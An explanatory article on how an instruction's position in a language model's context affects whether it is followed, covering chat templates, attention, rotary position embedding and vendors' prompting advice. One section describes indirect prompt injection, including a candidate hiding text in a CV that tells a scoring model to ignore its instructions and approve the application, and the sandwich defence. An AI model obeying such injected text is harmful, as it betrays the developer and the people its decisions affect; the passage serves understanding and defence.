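# How the position of an instruction in the context affects whether a language model follows it

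## How a model reads instructions as one sequence of text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chat assistants and AI agents run on such models, and people steer them mostly by writing instructions in ordinary language. A developer sets rules for the product, a user asks for something, and the surrounding software adds web pages, emails or files that neither of them wrote. The model receives all of this as one sequence, and an instruction's position in that sequence can affect whether the model follows it. Developers care about this because they want their rules to hold deep into a long conversation. Security researchers worry that anyone who can add text to a document that the model reads can also add an instruction.

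### From messages to tokens

A model works on tokens, which are items from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words are often single tokens, and fragments such as "ing" or "pre" make up the rest, as Phuong and Hutter describe in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every item in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The context is the whole sequence the model reads before producing the next token. It includes the reply so far, so it grows by one token at every step.

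A language model receives a chat as one sequence of tokens. According to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a popular library of open models, the software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content, and a template converts this list into the sequence. The template also inserts role markers, special tokens that show where a message begins and whose it is. Even two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers. One puts an opening and a closing marker around each user message, while the other puts a speaker label before every message. A system message with the developer's directives usually goes first. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, because without it a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

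OpenAI documents a more elaborate format for its gpt-oss models, with five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Each message has a start token, a header that gives the role, a token that separates the header from the content, the content itself, and an end token. When the model calls a tool, such as a weather service, the software adds the tool's output to the sequence as another message. The "developer" message holds what most people call the system prompt, which is the developer's instructions, normally placed first in the context under a system role. OpenAI also ranks the five roles for cases of conflict, with system at the top and tool at the bottom. Models learn this kind of ranking in training, and researchers call it an instruction hierarchy.

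The format does not enforce the ranking, because role markers are tokens that the model processes with the same arithmetic as the text around them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token.

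### One attention head in numbers

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors step by step. Attention is the only operation in which tokens exchange information, so an instruction can affect a later word only through attention.

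An attention head is one unit of this operation. It multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of the available tokens, and the comparison sets how much of each one's value goes into the update.

Suppose the context is "answer in English", with one token per word, and the head is updating "English", whose query is (2, 1). These numbers are invented, and real vectors are much longer.

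| Token | Key | Attention score | Score ÷ √2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.284 | (4, 0) |
| in | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.140 | (0, 2) |
| English | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 8.34 | 0.576 | (1, 1) |

The attention score is the dot product of query and key. For "answer" that is 2×1 + 1×0 = 2. The head divides each score by the square root of the vectors' length, here √2, because very large scores make training difficult. Then comes the softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each scaled score and divides by the total:

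$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The result is the attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the share of the update taken from token *j*. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the products: 0.284×(4, 0) + 0.140×(0, 2) + 0.576×(1, 1) ≈ (1.71, 0.86).

The weights always sum to 1, so one token's weight can rise only if the weight on other tokens falls. The exponential makes the weights sensitive to the scores. Raising the score of "answer" from 2 to 4 would raise its weight from 0.28 to 0.62.

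This calculation doesn't use word order. If "answer" and "in" swapped places but kept their keys and values, the update of "English" would be the same. Designers therefore have to add position separately. Vaswani and colleagues added a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Many current models instead use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) count RoPE among the most widely adopted methods in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*

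### The causal mask, layers and residual connections

The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The head sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that token's weight zero. In the example, "answer" can attend only to itself, with weight 1, and "in" divides its attention between "answer" and itself. When a system prompt comes at the start of the context, the document and question after it cannot affect how the model processes it, but every later token can attend to the system prompt.

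A layer runs several heads in parallel (eight in the original transformer, 16 in the small open model Gemma 7B) and then passes each token separately through a small network. Models stack many layers. From the second layer on, the vectors that heads compare already contain information from earlier tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, point out that an early token thus influences a late one both directly and through the tokens in between. A rule at the top of the context could shape the reply through document tokens that carry information from it, even if the reply's tokens give the rule little direct attention.

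Each layer adds its result to a token's vector rather than replacing the vector. The residual connection is the path that carries the old vector unchanged past the layer, so the token's own content can survive many layers of mixing. After the last layer, the model converts the vector of the final token in the context into probabilities for the next token.

### Three things "position" can mean

Suppose an assistant's system prompt contains the instruction "answer in English". The software then pastes in a 9,000-token document that contains the line "answer in French", and the user's question comes last. Which language will the model reply in, and does the position of each line affect that?

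"Position" here could mean the distance from the start of the context, the distance to the start of the reply, or the order of the two conflicting instructions. People often confuse these. Suppose the system message has 20 tokens and the question with its markers has 30, so that the reply begins at token 9,051. The table shows how a few rearrangements affect each one.

| Arrangement | English line: from start | English line: to reply | French line: from start | French line: to reply | Later instruction |
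|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French line mid-document | 10 | 9,041 | 4,551 | 4,500 | French |
| French line near the document's top | 10 | 9,041 | 51 | 9,000 | French |
| French line mid-document, then 5,000 extra tokens | 10 | 14,041 | 4,551 | 9,500 | French |
| System message after the document | 9,010 | 41 | 4,531 | 4,520 | English |

Moving the French line within the document changes its distance from the start and its distance to the reply, but not the order. Adding text after the line changes only its distance to the reply. That distance also grows by one with each token the model writes, while the distance from the start stays the same. Moving the system message after the document changes both distances and the order.

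In a context of fixed length, an instruction's distance from the start and its distance from the reply always add up to the same total, so moving the instruction cannot show which distance affects whether the model follows it. Separating their effects requires contexts of different lengths. Roles add another complication, because a developer who moves a rule from the top to the bottom often also moves it from the system message to the user's message, which changes its role marker as well as its position.

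Primacy bias means that text near the start of the context influences a model more than its content warrants, and recency bias is the same effect for text near the end. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*. They put a short relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end of distracting text and asked open models questions about it. Their primacy score is accuracy with the passage first minus accuracy with it in the middle, and their recency score is accuracy with it last minus accuracy with it in the middle. They also varied the length of the input relative to the context window, the most tokens a model can take. When the input filled up to half the window, accuracy was higher with the passage at either end than in the middle. In longer inputs, the advantage of the start shrank, while the advantage of the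 end held fairly steady. Distance from the start alone cannot explain why the first passage lost some of its advantage, because that distance did not change.

### When the line in the document is an attack

A language teacher's worksheet could contain the French line in good faith. But if someone added the line to a document to steer the assistant, it is a prompt injection, which is an instruction placed in material that the developer only wanted the model to process, with the aim of making the model obey it. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Security researchers call this form indirect because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later process. The attacker can choose where the line goes in the document,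 but the developer decides where the document goes in the context.

Researchers usually measure such attacks by the attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of attacked inputs on which the model follows the injected instruction. If the French line is in 200 test documents and the assistant answers 30 of the questions in French, the ASR is 15%. The ASR measures only whether the attack succeeded, so an assistant that answered the other 170 questions with an error message would have the same ASR as one that answered them properly in English.

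### Finding a fact is not obeying an instruction

Much of the evidence on position, including that of Veseli and colleagues, comes from tests of whether a model can find or use a fact in a long text, which is a different task from obeying an instruction. If the user asked which language the document requests, a model that didn't answer "French" would have failed to retrieve a fact. But the model should still write that answer in English.

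A model can restate an instruction accurately and still fail to follow it. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with hard constraints, then had a simulated user press for more novelty and more components over several turns. After each of the first five turns, the study asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation. Accuracy on the last restatement averaged 97.3%. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of pressured runs in which the model restated the constraints correctly but still strayed from them ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%, so the exact rates depend on the judge. Most of the lapses under the Opus judge were stretched constraints rather than plain violations. Human raters saw the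 same drift, finding violations in 7.7% of single-turn runs and 36.6% of pressured ones. The number of turns alone does not explain the drift, since adherence held up better over the same number of turns when the user only typed "Continue."

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) kept a formatting instruction in the same place and added tasks after it. Three models followed the instruction 86% to 89% of the time without the added tasks, and 67% to 72% of the time with five arithmetic problems added. Mittal describes the instruction's position as fixed, which is true relative to the start of the context, but the added problems put it further from the reply. That extra distance seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, because adding a long news article to summarise lowered Llama-3.3-70B's compliance by about 2 points, while the five problems lowered it by 18.5.

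Following one instruction can also make another harder to follow, whereas a model can report two facts side by side. For example, it is hard to write 300 words without repeating any word. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) added up to ten checkable instructions to each query, after ruling out direct contradictions. Llama-3.3-70B followed 88% of the instructions when there were two and 66% when there were ten. Compliance was lower when pairs of instructions were hard to satisfy together.

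*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) did find, however, that a constraint's place in a list significantly affected whether models followed it. Mixtral, Gemini and Claude models complied more with later constraints, but the other models did not. So a particular model's retrieval curve may well resemble its obedience curve, but only a test with instructions can show that it does.

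## Three views of how much position matters

People who write prompts disagree about where an instruction should go. Some put it last, some put it first, and others think the choice hardly matters on a well-trained model. Most of what they have published is practical advice rather than theory, so listing a company under a view below usually means only that its advice makes sense if the view is right. A company can appear under more than one view because its advice changes from model to model.

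### Later text has the advantage

An instruction at the end of the context is only a few tokens from the reply. If attention heads give more weight to nearby tokens, because of RoPE or because of what they learned in training, that instruction will have more influence when the model starts to write. There is also little text after it that could distract the model or countermand the instruction. The causal mask lets tokens attend only to earlier text, so an instruction placed after a document can attend to it, while one placed before it cannot. The vectors of the later instruction's tokens can therefore come to hold information about how the instruction applies to the document.

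A late instruction's advantage in distance shrinks as the reply grows. In the earlier example, the English line was 9,041 tokens from the start of the reply when the system message came first and 41 tokens away when it came after the document, so the late line was about 220 times nearer. Once the model has written 1,000 tokens, the distances are 10,041 and 1,041, and the late line is about 10 times nearer. Anyone who relies on nearness in a long task therefore has a reason to repeat the reminder.

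In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saw Claude 2 give worse answers about the very end of a document after examples were added to the prompt. Anthropic suggested that the examples had pushed the relevant passage further from the answer. It concluded that instructions belong at the end of the prompt, where Claude would recall them best, though it based this conclusion on evidence about finding facts.

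Google warns that, in complex requests, Gemini 3 may drop prohibitions, formatting rules and quantities such as word counts if they come too early in the prompt. Google recommends putting the source material first, then the main task, then these constraints.

### The opening has the advantage

If "list the legal risks" comes before a contract, the model can use that instruction while processing each clause, which it cannot do if the instruction comes after. The early instruction can also affect the reply through the indirect routes that Wu and colleagues point out.

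Training may add to this. Chat templates normally put the developer's rules first, so a model sees many training examples in which it should obey the text at the top. It could even learn to judge an instruction's authority by how close it is to the start.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) gives this view some support, since OpenAI found that a single set of instructions works better above long material than below it. The engineer Philipp Schmid, in *Gemini 3 Prompting* (2025), recommends putting behavioural constraints and role definitions in the system instruction or at the very top, so that they "anchor" the model's reasoning. This conflicts with Google's own advice for the same models on prohibitions, which are also behavioural constraints. Schmid's advice would put them at the top of the prompt, and Google's would put them at the end. On other constraints the two may be compatible,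 since Schmid may have general conduct in mind and Google word counts and formats. Schmid agrees with Google that specific instructions should follow a long document.

The custom of putting rules first is weak evidence for this view, because developers also do it to save money. A provider can store the keys and values for the start of a context and reuse them when the next request begins with the same tokens. The causal mask keeps them valid whatever text follows. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends putting static parts first and variable parts last for this reason, and does not claim there that the model obeys early text more.

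### Position matters little beside wording, roles and training

One view is that a model learns in training which text to obey, and can recognise that text by its wording and role markers wherever it appears. If so, the effects of position are flaws that better training can remove. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic describes something like this in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Earlier Claude models sometimes needed repeated instructions, or were more likely to follow instructions at the end of the context than at the start. Anthropic therefore sometimes covered the same tool in both the system prompt and the tool's description when writing prompts for Claude Code, its coding agent. With newer models, it found that it could delete the repeats.

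The deletions were part of a much larger cut, in which Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. It measured no loss on its coding evaluations, but it also dropped rules and examples and moved some material into files that the agent loads when needed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of position. The coding score could also stay the same even if the model ignored some instructions, such as one about code comments.

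There are clearer examples of the influence of wording. In Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, a block of instructions for long unattended tasks opens by telling the model that the user is not watching. Anthropic attributes much of the block's effect to that sentence and advises developers to keep it as written. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's general guide to current models, warns that emphasis written for less responsive models, such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool", may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use the tool too often.

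Roles can matter even when position stays fixed. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes how a developer can add a system message partway through a conversation. Claude would normally follow the same instruction in a user message at that point, but the system message takes precedence if the instruction conflicts with what the user wants. When two system messages conflict, the later one overrides the earlier. Anthropic documents this as intended behaviour, so it need not be an effect of distance.

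Training can also make a model less likely to follow an instruction late in the context. Anthropic trains Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to resist prompt injection in tool results. As a side effect, these models can mistake a system message right after a tool result for untrusted text and ignore it, even though it is near the end of the context. If the user types something while the model is working, Anthropic advises putting that text after the last result in the user message that carries the tool results.

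### Two statements about GPT-4.1

OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1 contains two statements that seem to contradict each other. OpenAI recommends placing instructions both above and below long material, which worked better than either position alone. If the instructions appear only once, above works better than below. Its suggested prompt outline also uses both ends, with the role and instructions first, the context near the end, and final instructions last. Yet in its debugging advice, OpenAI writes that when instructions conflict, GPT-4.1 tends to follow the one closer to the end of the prompt. The guide draws on internal testing, but OpenAI gives no figures for either statement.

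The statements are compatible because they describe different situations. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is given only the instruction "answer in English" and follows it 95 times out of 100 when it is above a document and 90 times out of 100 in a separate test where it is below. If "answer in English" is above the document and "answer in French" is below it, the model cannot obey both. It might answer in French 70 times out of 100, perhaps because people who give a second instruction usually mean it to replace the first. The first two rates do not determine the third, so a model can be slightly better at following an early instruction on its own and still follow a later one when the two conflict.

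A developer may need to consider both questions at once. Writing the English line once, above the document, suits plain compliance, but it puts the line before any French line inside the document. Writing it both above and below the document covers both cases. Security researchers call this repetition the sandwich defence when the document is untrusted. But OpenAI's remark about conflicts is advice for people debugging their own prompts, where both instructions usually come from the developer, so GPT-4.1 might treat a line in a tool result differently.

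### How the advice has changed

| Developer and model | Where instructions should go | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 2 (2023) | At the end of the prompt | Better recall |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 (2025) | Above and below long material, or above if given once | Better results in internal tests |
| Google, Gemini 3 (as of January 2026) | After the data, with key restrictions last | The model may drop early constraints |
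| Anthropic, current Claude models (as of November 2026) | Below long documents | Better performance |

Anthropic's advice on long documents has barely changed. In 2024, *Long context window tips* recommended putting documents at the top and the question at the end, and applied this to every Claude model up to the Claude 3 family. The current guide recommends the same order for inputs of 20,000 tokens or more. In June 2026, it still included Anthropic's claim that putting the query at the end could improve response quality by up to 30% in tests. Anthropic had removed the figure by November, though the guide still describes the order as an improvement for all models. Response quality is a broad measure, and for questions about documents it depends heavily on finding the right facts.

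The bigger change is in Anthropic's advice on repetition within a prompt. Shihipar lists "Repeat yourself" among practices that newer Claude models have made obsolete. Anthropic still uses late reminders to steer long tasks, however. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes makes one tool call per turn where it could make several at once, and Anthropic recommends adding a one-sentence reminder at the end of the request. The developer's software sends the reminder again after each batch of tool results, and Anthropic's system hides the older copies, so the model reads only one copy, always close to what it writes next.

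Google's advice on order has become more definite. *Prompt design strategies*, its older general guide to Gemini, says only that the order of content can sometimes affect the response. It suggests that developers try three arrangements of examples, context and input. For Gemini 3, Google recommends a particular order and identifies the kinds of instruction that work less well in the wrong place.

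OpenAI has moved the other way. Its guides for models after GPT-4.1 concentrate on removing conflicting instructions, though its documentation still included the placement advice in *Using GPT-4.1* in September 2026. According to the *GPT-5 prompting guide*, contradictory instructions can harm GPT-5 more than other models because it spends reasoning tokens, the text a model generates before answering, on trying to reconcile them "rather than picking one instruction at random". For problems with GPT-5.1's behaviour, OpenAI tells developers to check for conflicting instructions and make their prompts clear.

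OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* has no rule about placing instructions at the start or end of the context. It warns that conflicting guidance in a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task, may make GPT-6 Astra stop work early. Its remedy is a sentence giving the user's instructions precedence over the skill's. This fits the view that wording matters more than position, but the evidence is thin, because OpenAI could have left position out of the guide without having found that it no longer has an effect.

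For a prompt with a long document and a single set of instructions, OpenAI advises putting the instructions above the document for GPT-4.1, while Anthropic and Google advise putting them below it. All three companies may be right about their own models. If so, the causal mask alone cannot determine which position works better, because language models of this kind generally share it. Differences in training, or in the tasks each company tested, would have to explain the disagreement.

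### Where the views part

Experiments can test the views on five questions.

1. Does RoPE favour near text? If the rotation itself weakens attention to distant tokens, late instructions have an advantage built into the model's design. If it doesn't, any such advantage must come from what the heads have learned, and further training could change it.
2. What does the whole network do? Each head might prefer near tokens while the many indirect routes through the layers still favoured the opening. Residual connections complicate this, because they preserve each token's own content.
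3. Does moving an instruction change how often the model follows it? A fair test keeps the wording and role the same and has no rival instruction. Those who think position matters little expect a small change on recent models, smaller than the change from rewording the instruction or giving it another role.
4. When two instructions conflict, does the later one win? A preference for the later of two system messages may just be sensible updating. It would be more worrying if a late line in a document beat an earlier system message.
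5. Can a defender rely on any of this? A placement that works nine times out of ten is useful to a developer with cooperative users. An attacker can keep rewording an injected line until it reaches the tenth case.

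## Does rotary position embedding weaken attention to distant instructions?

The view that later text has the advantage rests partly on a claim about RoPE. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *RoFormer* and listed as one of its benefits that the dependency between two tokens decays with the distance between them. Barbero and colleagues call this a common belief and argue against it.

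### How rotation turns position into distance

RoPE acts on queries and keys just before the head compares them, and it leaves the values alone. It splits each query and each key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. If a token's position ID is *p*, RoPE turns the arrow by an angle of *p*θ, where θ is the pair's frequency in radians per token. (A full turn is 2π radians, about 6.28.)

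Take a single pair, with the query (q₁, q₂) at position *i* and the key (k₁, k₂) at an earlier position *j*. The rotated query is

$$(q_1\cos i\theta - q_2\sin i\theta,\;\; q_1\sin i\theta + q_2\cos i\theta)$$

and the rotated key has the same form with *j* in place of *i*. Their dot product has eight terms, which the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a difference reduce to

$$(q_1k_1+q_2k_2)\cos m\theta + (q_1k_2-q_2k_1)\sin m\theta, \qquad m = i-j$$

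The two positions now appear only through the relative distance *m*. The head sums the results for all its pairs to get the attention score. RoPE gets a token's place only from its position ID, so software that changes the IDs also changes the distances.

In the earlier example, "English" had the query (2, 1) and "answer", two tokens before it, had the key (1, 0), which gave a score of 2. If RoPE turned this pair by 1 radian per token, the score would be 2 cos 2 − sin 2, or about −1.74. At 0.01 radians per token, it would be about 1.98. Adding 5,000 tokens in front of the sentence would turn both arrows by the same extra angle, so neither score would change as long as the query and key before rotation stayed the same.

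### Fast pairs, slow pairs and the base

Each pair has its own frequency. In a head whose queries have *d* numbers, the frequencies are

$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/d}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, d/2-1$$

where *b* is a constant that the designer chooses, called the base. The first pair always turns by 1 radian per token, and the last turns by roughly 1/*b*. Su and colleagues used a base of 10,000, while Meta's Llama 3 uses 500,000.

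The base makes a large difference to an instruction at the top of a long document. Suppose a head has 64 pairs and the English line is 9,041 tokens from the reply, as in the first arrangement above. The fastest pair rotates more than 1,400 times over that distance. The slowest pair rotates about 60 degrees if the base is 10,000, which halves its contribution if the key started in line with the query. With a base of 500,000, it rotates little more than 1 degree, and its contribution is almost unchanged.

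Developers can also extend a trained model to longer contexts by dividing every frequency by the same factor, a method called position interpolation. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) explain in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* that each distance then gets the angles that a shorter distance had before. With a factor of 4, the pairs turn as far over 9,041 tokens as they used to over about 2,260. This lets the model cover more text, but it makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart.

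### The case for decay

Su and colleagues' argument concerns an upper limit on the score. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, give it in this form:

$$|\text{score}(m)| \le \max_l |h_{l+1}-h_l| \times \sum_{n=1}^{d/2} |S_n(m)|, \qquad S_n(m) = \sum_{l=0}^{n-1} e^{\mathrm{i}m\theta_l}$$

Here *hₗ* is a complex number that combines the *l*-th pairs of the query and key before rotation. The first factor depends only on the unrotated query and key, and the second only on the distance and the frequencies.

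*CoMemo* (2025) writes out the proof, which uses summation by parts. It rewrites the score as a sum of running totals *S*, each multiplied by the difference between neighbouring values of *h* (the value after the last pair counts as zero). It then replaces every difference with the largest one. Each running total adds up arrows of length 1, one for each pair so far. At distance zero, the arrows all point the same way, so the *n*-th total has length *n*. At greater distances, they point in different directions and partly cancel, which is why the limit tends to fall.

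Men and colleagues add a second argument, which bears more directly on instructions because it concerns whether a head can pick out a token that matches what it is looking for. They compare two keys at the same distance. One resembles the query, apart from some random noise, and the other is random. If the numbers in the vectors are independent and have the same standard deviation σ, the matching key's expected advantage in score is 2σ²B(*m*), where

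$$B(m) = \sum_{i=0}^{d/2-1}\cos(m\theta_i)$$

At distance zero, a matching key points the same way as the query in every pair of dimensions. At distance *m*, the key and query differ by an angle of *m*θᵢ in pair *i*, which multiplies that pair's contribution to the attention score by cos(*m*θᵢ).

Suppose a head has only two pairs, with frequencies of 1 and 0.01 radians per token.

| Distance *m* | Fast pair, cos *m* | Slow pair, cos 0.01*m* | B(*m*) |
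|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 1.40 |
| 314 | 0.99 | −1.00 | −0.01 |

The advantage rises and falls as distance grows. It almost vanishes within three tokens, returns to 70% of its starting value at distance 100, and is gone again at 314. In a real head with dozens of pairs, the fast cosines largely cancel one another, so the curve is smoother and trends downwards, though it still has bumps.

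Where B(*m*) is negative, a random key scores higher on average than a matching one. Men and colleagues therefore calculated the smallest base that keeps B(*m*) from going negative anywhere in a context of a given length. This minimum is about 27,000 for 4,000 tokens, 84,000 for 8,000 and 7.8 million for 128,000. Llama 2's base of 10,000 is below the minimum for its 4,096-token context. Men and colleagues accept that the limit isn't strict, because several layers together can carry information further than one head can.

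Their experiments fit the calculation fairly well. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on contexts of 4,096 tokens, using a base of only 100, and it could retrieve information from only about the last 500 tokens. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 32,000-token contexts with various bases. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, hardly differed between bases, but accuracy at retrieving a particular sentence dropped sharply when the base was below the calculated minimum. So a model can continue a long text fluently even when it effectively can't retrieve a line near the top. These experiments tested whether models that are now old could find facts, not whether they followed instructions, but a model that can't find an instruction is unlikely to follow it.

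### A falling limit is not a falling score

An upper limit shows only what the score cannot exceed, and this one can be very loose. Suppose each of a head's 64 pairs contributes 1 to the score at distance zero. The score is then 64, and no rotation can make it larger, but the limit at distance zero is 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080. The limit could fall by a factor of 32, to 65, without ruling out any score the head could otherwise produce.

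Barbero and colleagues object more generally that attention scores need not decay with distance, because a query and key that start out misaligned can become aligned as the distance between them grows. The argument for decay assumes that the two vectors start out aligned, so rotation can only lower their score. When they tested such a case by setting every number in both vectors to 1, the score did seem to decay with distance.

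They prove that for any nonzero query and any distance, there is a key that makes attention peak at that distance. They construct the key by copying the query and rotating each pair of coordinates in advance, so that RoPE's rotation cancels this one at the chosen distance. With the two frequencies in the table and a chosen distance of 100, the scores at 0, 3, 100 and 314 tokens become 1.40, −0.36, 2.00 and 0.39. This method suits fixed distances, such as one token back. It would be less useful for following a rule at the top of the context, because the distance to the rule varies between prompts and grows with every token of the reply.

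Barbero and colleagues also show that if the numbers in the query and key are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. This is compatible with the result of Men and colleagues, which is about keys that resemble the query. Neither assumption describes a trained head exactly. RoPE weakens one kind of match, and the model's learned matrices determine whether an instruction's keys match the reply's queries in that way.

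Papers still state the decay as a general fact. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Distance*, quote the upper limit and write that the rotations cancel out, "strictly driving the attention magnitude to decay". That does not follow from the limit. In experiments on models that read both images and text, they found that the share of attention on an image fell as the text between it and the question grew. They accept that some of the fall is dilution, since more tokens compete for the same total. But they trained a model based on Qwen2.5-3B in which the distance between text and image stays constant, however much text comes between them, and its average accuracy in long contexts was 4.1% higher than that of a version with ordinary rotary encoding. So distance can reduce a trained model's accuracy, at least with images.

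Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real*, also treat decay as a property of RoPE, but their method shows that a head could easily avoid it. They add heads in which every query pair gets an extra quarter turn. This replaces the cosines in B(*m*) with sines, which are zero at distance zero and then rise. A pair with a frequency of 0.01 would contribute most at a distance of 157 tokens. In small models of 376 and 776 million parameters, the extra heads were mainly responsible for handling long-range dependencies, and the models scored better on average than ones with standard RoPE. Liu and colleagues point out that a head using only the extra quarter turn would have the same design as a standard head. An ordinary RoPE model could therefore learn a preference for distant text in some of its heads.

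### What trained heads do with the frequencies

Barbero and colleagues examined which frequencies Google's Gemma 7B uses. They measured the average length of the query and key arrows in each of a head's 128 pairs while the model read ten quotations from Shakespeare. A pair with short arrows can have only a small effect on the score, because the dot product of two arrows cannot exceed the product of their lengths.

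The slowest pairs had much longer arrows on average, in every layer. The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no such pattern, so the rotation is the likely cause. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with this. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow pairs carry the meaning of tokens, because their contribution changes least when a token moves.

A few heads, mainly in the first and last layers, relied on the fastest-rotating pairs. One head in the first layer attends to the token just before the current one, whatever that token is, and another attends to the current token itself. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with no positional encoding cannot learn either pattern, because repeated tokens have identical keys and so get identical scores.

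Another RoPE head attends by default to the special token at the start of the context, but if an apostrophe comes immediately before the current token, it attends to that instead. Barbero and colleagues think that the head's fast pairs detect the apostrophe while its slow pairs maintain attention to the start.

Long arrows show that a pair could matter, but not that the model needs it. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, tested whether models need the pairs by disabling some of them. They gave three models questions, each with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. They then picked the heads that attended most strongly to the documents and set some of the 128 numbers in those heads' queries to zero. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

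| Model | Document with the answer | Nothing disabled | Fastest 16 disabled | Slowest 16 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | First | 60.5 | 60.8 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Last | 48.6 | 50.3 | 52.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | First | 59.3 | 60.2 | 42.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Last | 57.2 | 57.5 | 56.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | First | 60.4 | 63.8 | 19.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Last | 58.6 | 61.1 | 19.5 |

Disabling the fastest-rotating pairs did no harm in any of these cases. Disabling the slowest pairs severely reduced Llama's accuracy when the answer was in the first document, far from the question, but not when it was in the last. OLMo showed a milder version of the same pattern. Qwen lost about two thirds of its accuracy in both positions, so it seems to depend on its slow pairs for nearby text as well.

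Chiang and Yogatama's explanation is that the distance between a head's current position and the distant information it retrieves varies. Over a long distance, a fast pair could have turned to any angle, so it doesn't reliably raise the score. The same is true for an instruction at the top of a long document. If the model attends to the instruction directly, it probably does so through the slow pairs, where the rotation has least effect.

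### At long range, unpredictability

Even slowly rotating pairs become misaligned over a long enough distance. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) prove in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that as the context grows, RoPE gradually loses its preference for nearer text, until it is no more likely to favour a nearer position than one substantially farther away. It also stops ranking tokens consistently. A key that scores higher than another at one position may score lower at a different position, and the probability of this reversal approaches 0.5.

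This weakens the argument that instructions should go last because RoPE favours nearby text. At extreme lengths, the rotation adds noise instead of consistently favouring text near the end. But the result holds in the limit of long contexts, and a model with a large base may be far from that limit at 9,000 tokens. Du and colleagues also find that raising the base helps a head distinguish tokens but makes it worse at distinguishing positions. In their experiments, using many heads and layers did not overcome these problems.

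Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, measure two failures of rotary position embedding in trained models. In the first, which they call semantic reversal, a query gives one key a higher score than another at distance zero, but a lower score when both keys are at some greater distance. For instance, a head that finds the reply's language might score "English" above an irrelevant word from the document when both are 41 tokens away, but below it when both are 9,041 tokens away. The second failure is positional insensitivity, in which moving a key by one token barely changes its score.

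Reducing one failure tends to cause the other. Fast pairs make neighbouring positions distinguishable, but over a long context their combined contribution behaves like random noise with an average near zero, which can reverse a preference between two keys. Slow pairs keep preferences stable but hardly change when a token shifts by one position. Wu, Du and Peng prove that, under certain conditions, a given comparison between two keys must show one failure or the other beyond some context length.

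They then looked at 49 long-context task settings. Reasoning tasks suffered mostly from semantic reversal and retrieval tasks from positional insensitivity. In the best cases, adjusting the strength of the fast pairs without further training raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gains this large from changing only the fast pairs suggest that some long-context errors come from how position enters the attention score rather than from a lack of ability. None of the tasks was designed to test whether a model obeys a distant rule, but semantic reversal could make a model miss a rule just as it makes it miss a fact.

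### Models with little or no rotation

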